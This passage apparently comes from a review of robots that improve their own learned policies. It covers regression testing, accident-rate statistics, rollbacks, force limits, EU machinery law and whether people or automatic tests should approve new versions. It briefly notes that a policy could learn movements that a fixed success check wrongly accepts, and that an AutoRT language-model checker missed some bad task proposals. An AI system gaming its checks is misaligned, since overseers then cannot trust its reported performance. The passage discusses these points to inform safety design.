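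Testing many tasks makes false alarms more likely. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of showing a loss that isn't real, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will. Developers can repeat the test for any task on which the policy seems to have got worse.

Small losses can also add up over several rounds. If each policy is one point worse than the last, the change will usually be too small to detect by comparing it with the previous version, but after ten rounds the loss will be ten points. Han and colleagues therefore recommend measuring old skills against a fixed reference.

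Measuring the rate of rare accidents takes even more testing. If a robot completes 100 attempts without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts without an accident. If a safety system steps in during the tests, the results reflect both the policy and the safety system. Developers have to count these interventions, because frequent ones can hide the fact that the policy is getting worse.

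If a released policy turns out to be worse than the previous version, developers can roll back. Han and colleagues point out that this may mean restoring matching versions of the policy, memory, tools and controller. For example, the robot may move differently if the old policy runs with newer control software. A rollback also can't repair anything the robot has already broken.

### Limits during unattended practice

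Practice is riskier than repeating a skill the robot has already learned, because the robot has to try movements that may not work. It can press too hard on a jammed part or knock a bottle off the table, and people may not notice for hours.

ENPIRE's gripper closes until it reaches a set force, instead of moving to a fixed width. If a pin misses its hole, the robot stalls rather than pushing until something breaks. Xiao and colleagues consider this force limit essential because nobody watches the eight robots while they work. RoboCat's arms also used a controller that yields to contact forces.

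AutoRT's written rules also barred tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical equipment. These rules only limit which tasks a robot takes on, so a robot that follows them could still hit someone while reaching for a sponge. The language model that checked the proposals also missed some bad ones. AutoRT's robots therefore stopped when the force on their joints was too high, and a supervisor with an off switch kept them in sight.

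### What EU law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006, as the Northern Ireland Assembly notes in a paper on the change. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), manufacturers can assess most products themselves, but six categories of machinery need an outside assessor. Two of these concern machine learning:

- safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure a safety function
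- machines with built-in systems of this kind, in which case the assessor examines only those systems.

A robot that learns to fold shirts therefore doesn't automatically need an outside assessor. Its learned policy doesn't ensure a safety function if a conventional force limiter protects people, but a self-evolving camera system that stops the arm when someone comes close does. The wording of these categories leaves unclear whether a policy counts as "self-evolving" if it stays frozen during use and developers replace it after each round.

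As adopted in 2023, the regulation also requires that self-evolving control systems keep a machine within its defined task and movement space, and that people be able to correct the machine at any time.

The European Union changed the rules again in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Omnibus moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act to avoid overlaps with the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems therefore no longer apply directly to machinery.

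Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves a gap. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI-specific safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. Until then, manufacturers can follow technical standards written for the AI Act, but standards cannot create protections missing from the law. Ståhl and Romani give the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and keeps no record to explain why. They argue that the companies that design, make and deploy such machines should be responsible, not the driver.

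### More autonomy or a human gate

The main argument for more autonomy is that human attention is scarce. FIND's robot needed frequent help even with automatic task selection and judging. If people had to approve every change to the training code, ENPIRE's agents would spend much of their time waiting.

Automation also allows better testing. Comparing a policy that succeeds 90% of the time with one that succeeds 85% of the time takes nearly 1,400 total attempts, or about 23 robot-hours at one minute each. Few teams could reset and score that many attempts by hand after every round.

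The case for having a person approve each new version is that an automatic test measures only what its designers thought to include. A later policy could learn a movement that ENPIRE's fixed success check wrongly accepts, and someone watching the recordings might notice the mistake. People also have to decide which losses in performance are acceptable. AdaRSI's average rose because of bottle sorting, but a kitchen that mostly needs clean fruit might be better off with the earlier version.

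The experiments support testing every round more clearly than they support human approval. In the simulated experiments, the gate that raised success was an automatic test, and none of the robot studies compared a human gate with an automatic one. A person who sees only the scores from 100 attempts will miss a five-point loss just as software would, so human approval adds most when the reviewer also looks at recordings, results on old tasks and safety interventions.

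A sensible compromise is to let software update the policy during practice, on robots with strict limits on force and movement, and to require human approval before the policy runs anywhere else. This is harder when robots learn during ordinary use, because every update changes a policy that is already deployed.
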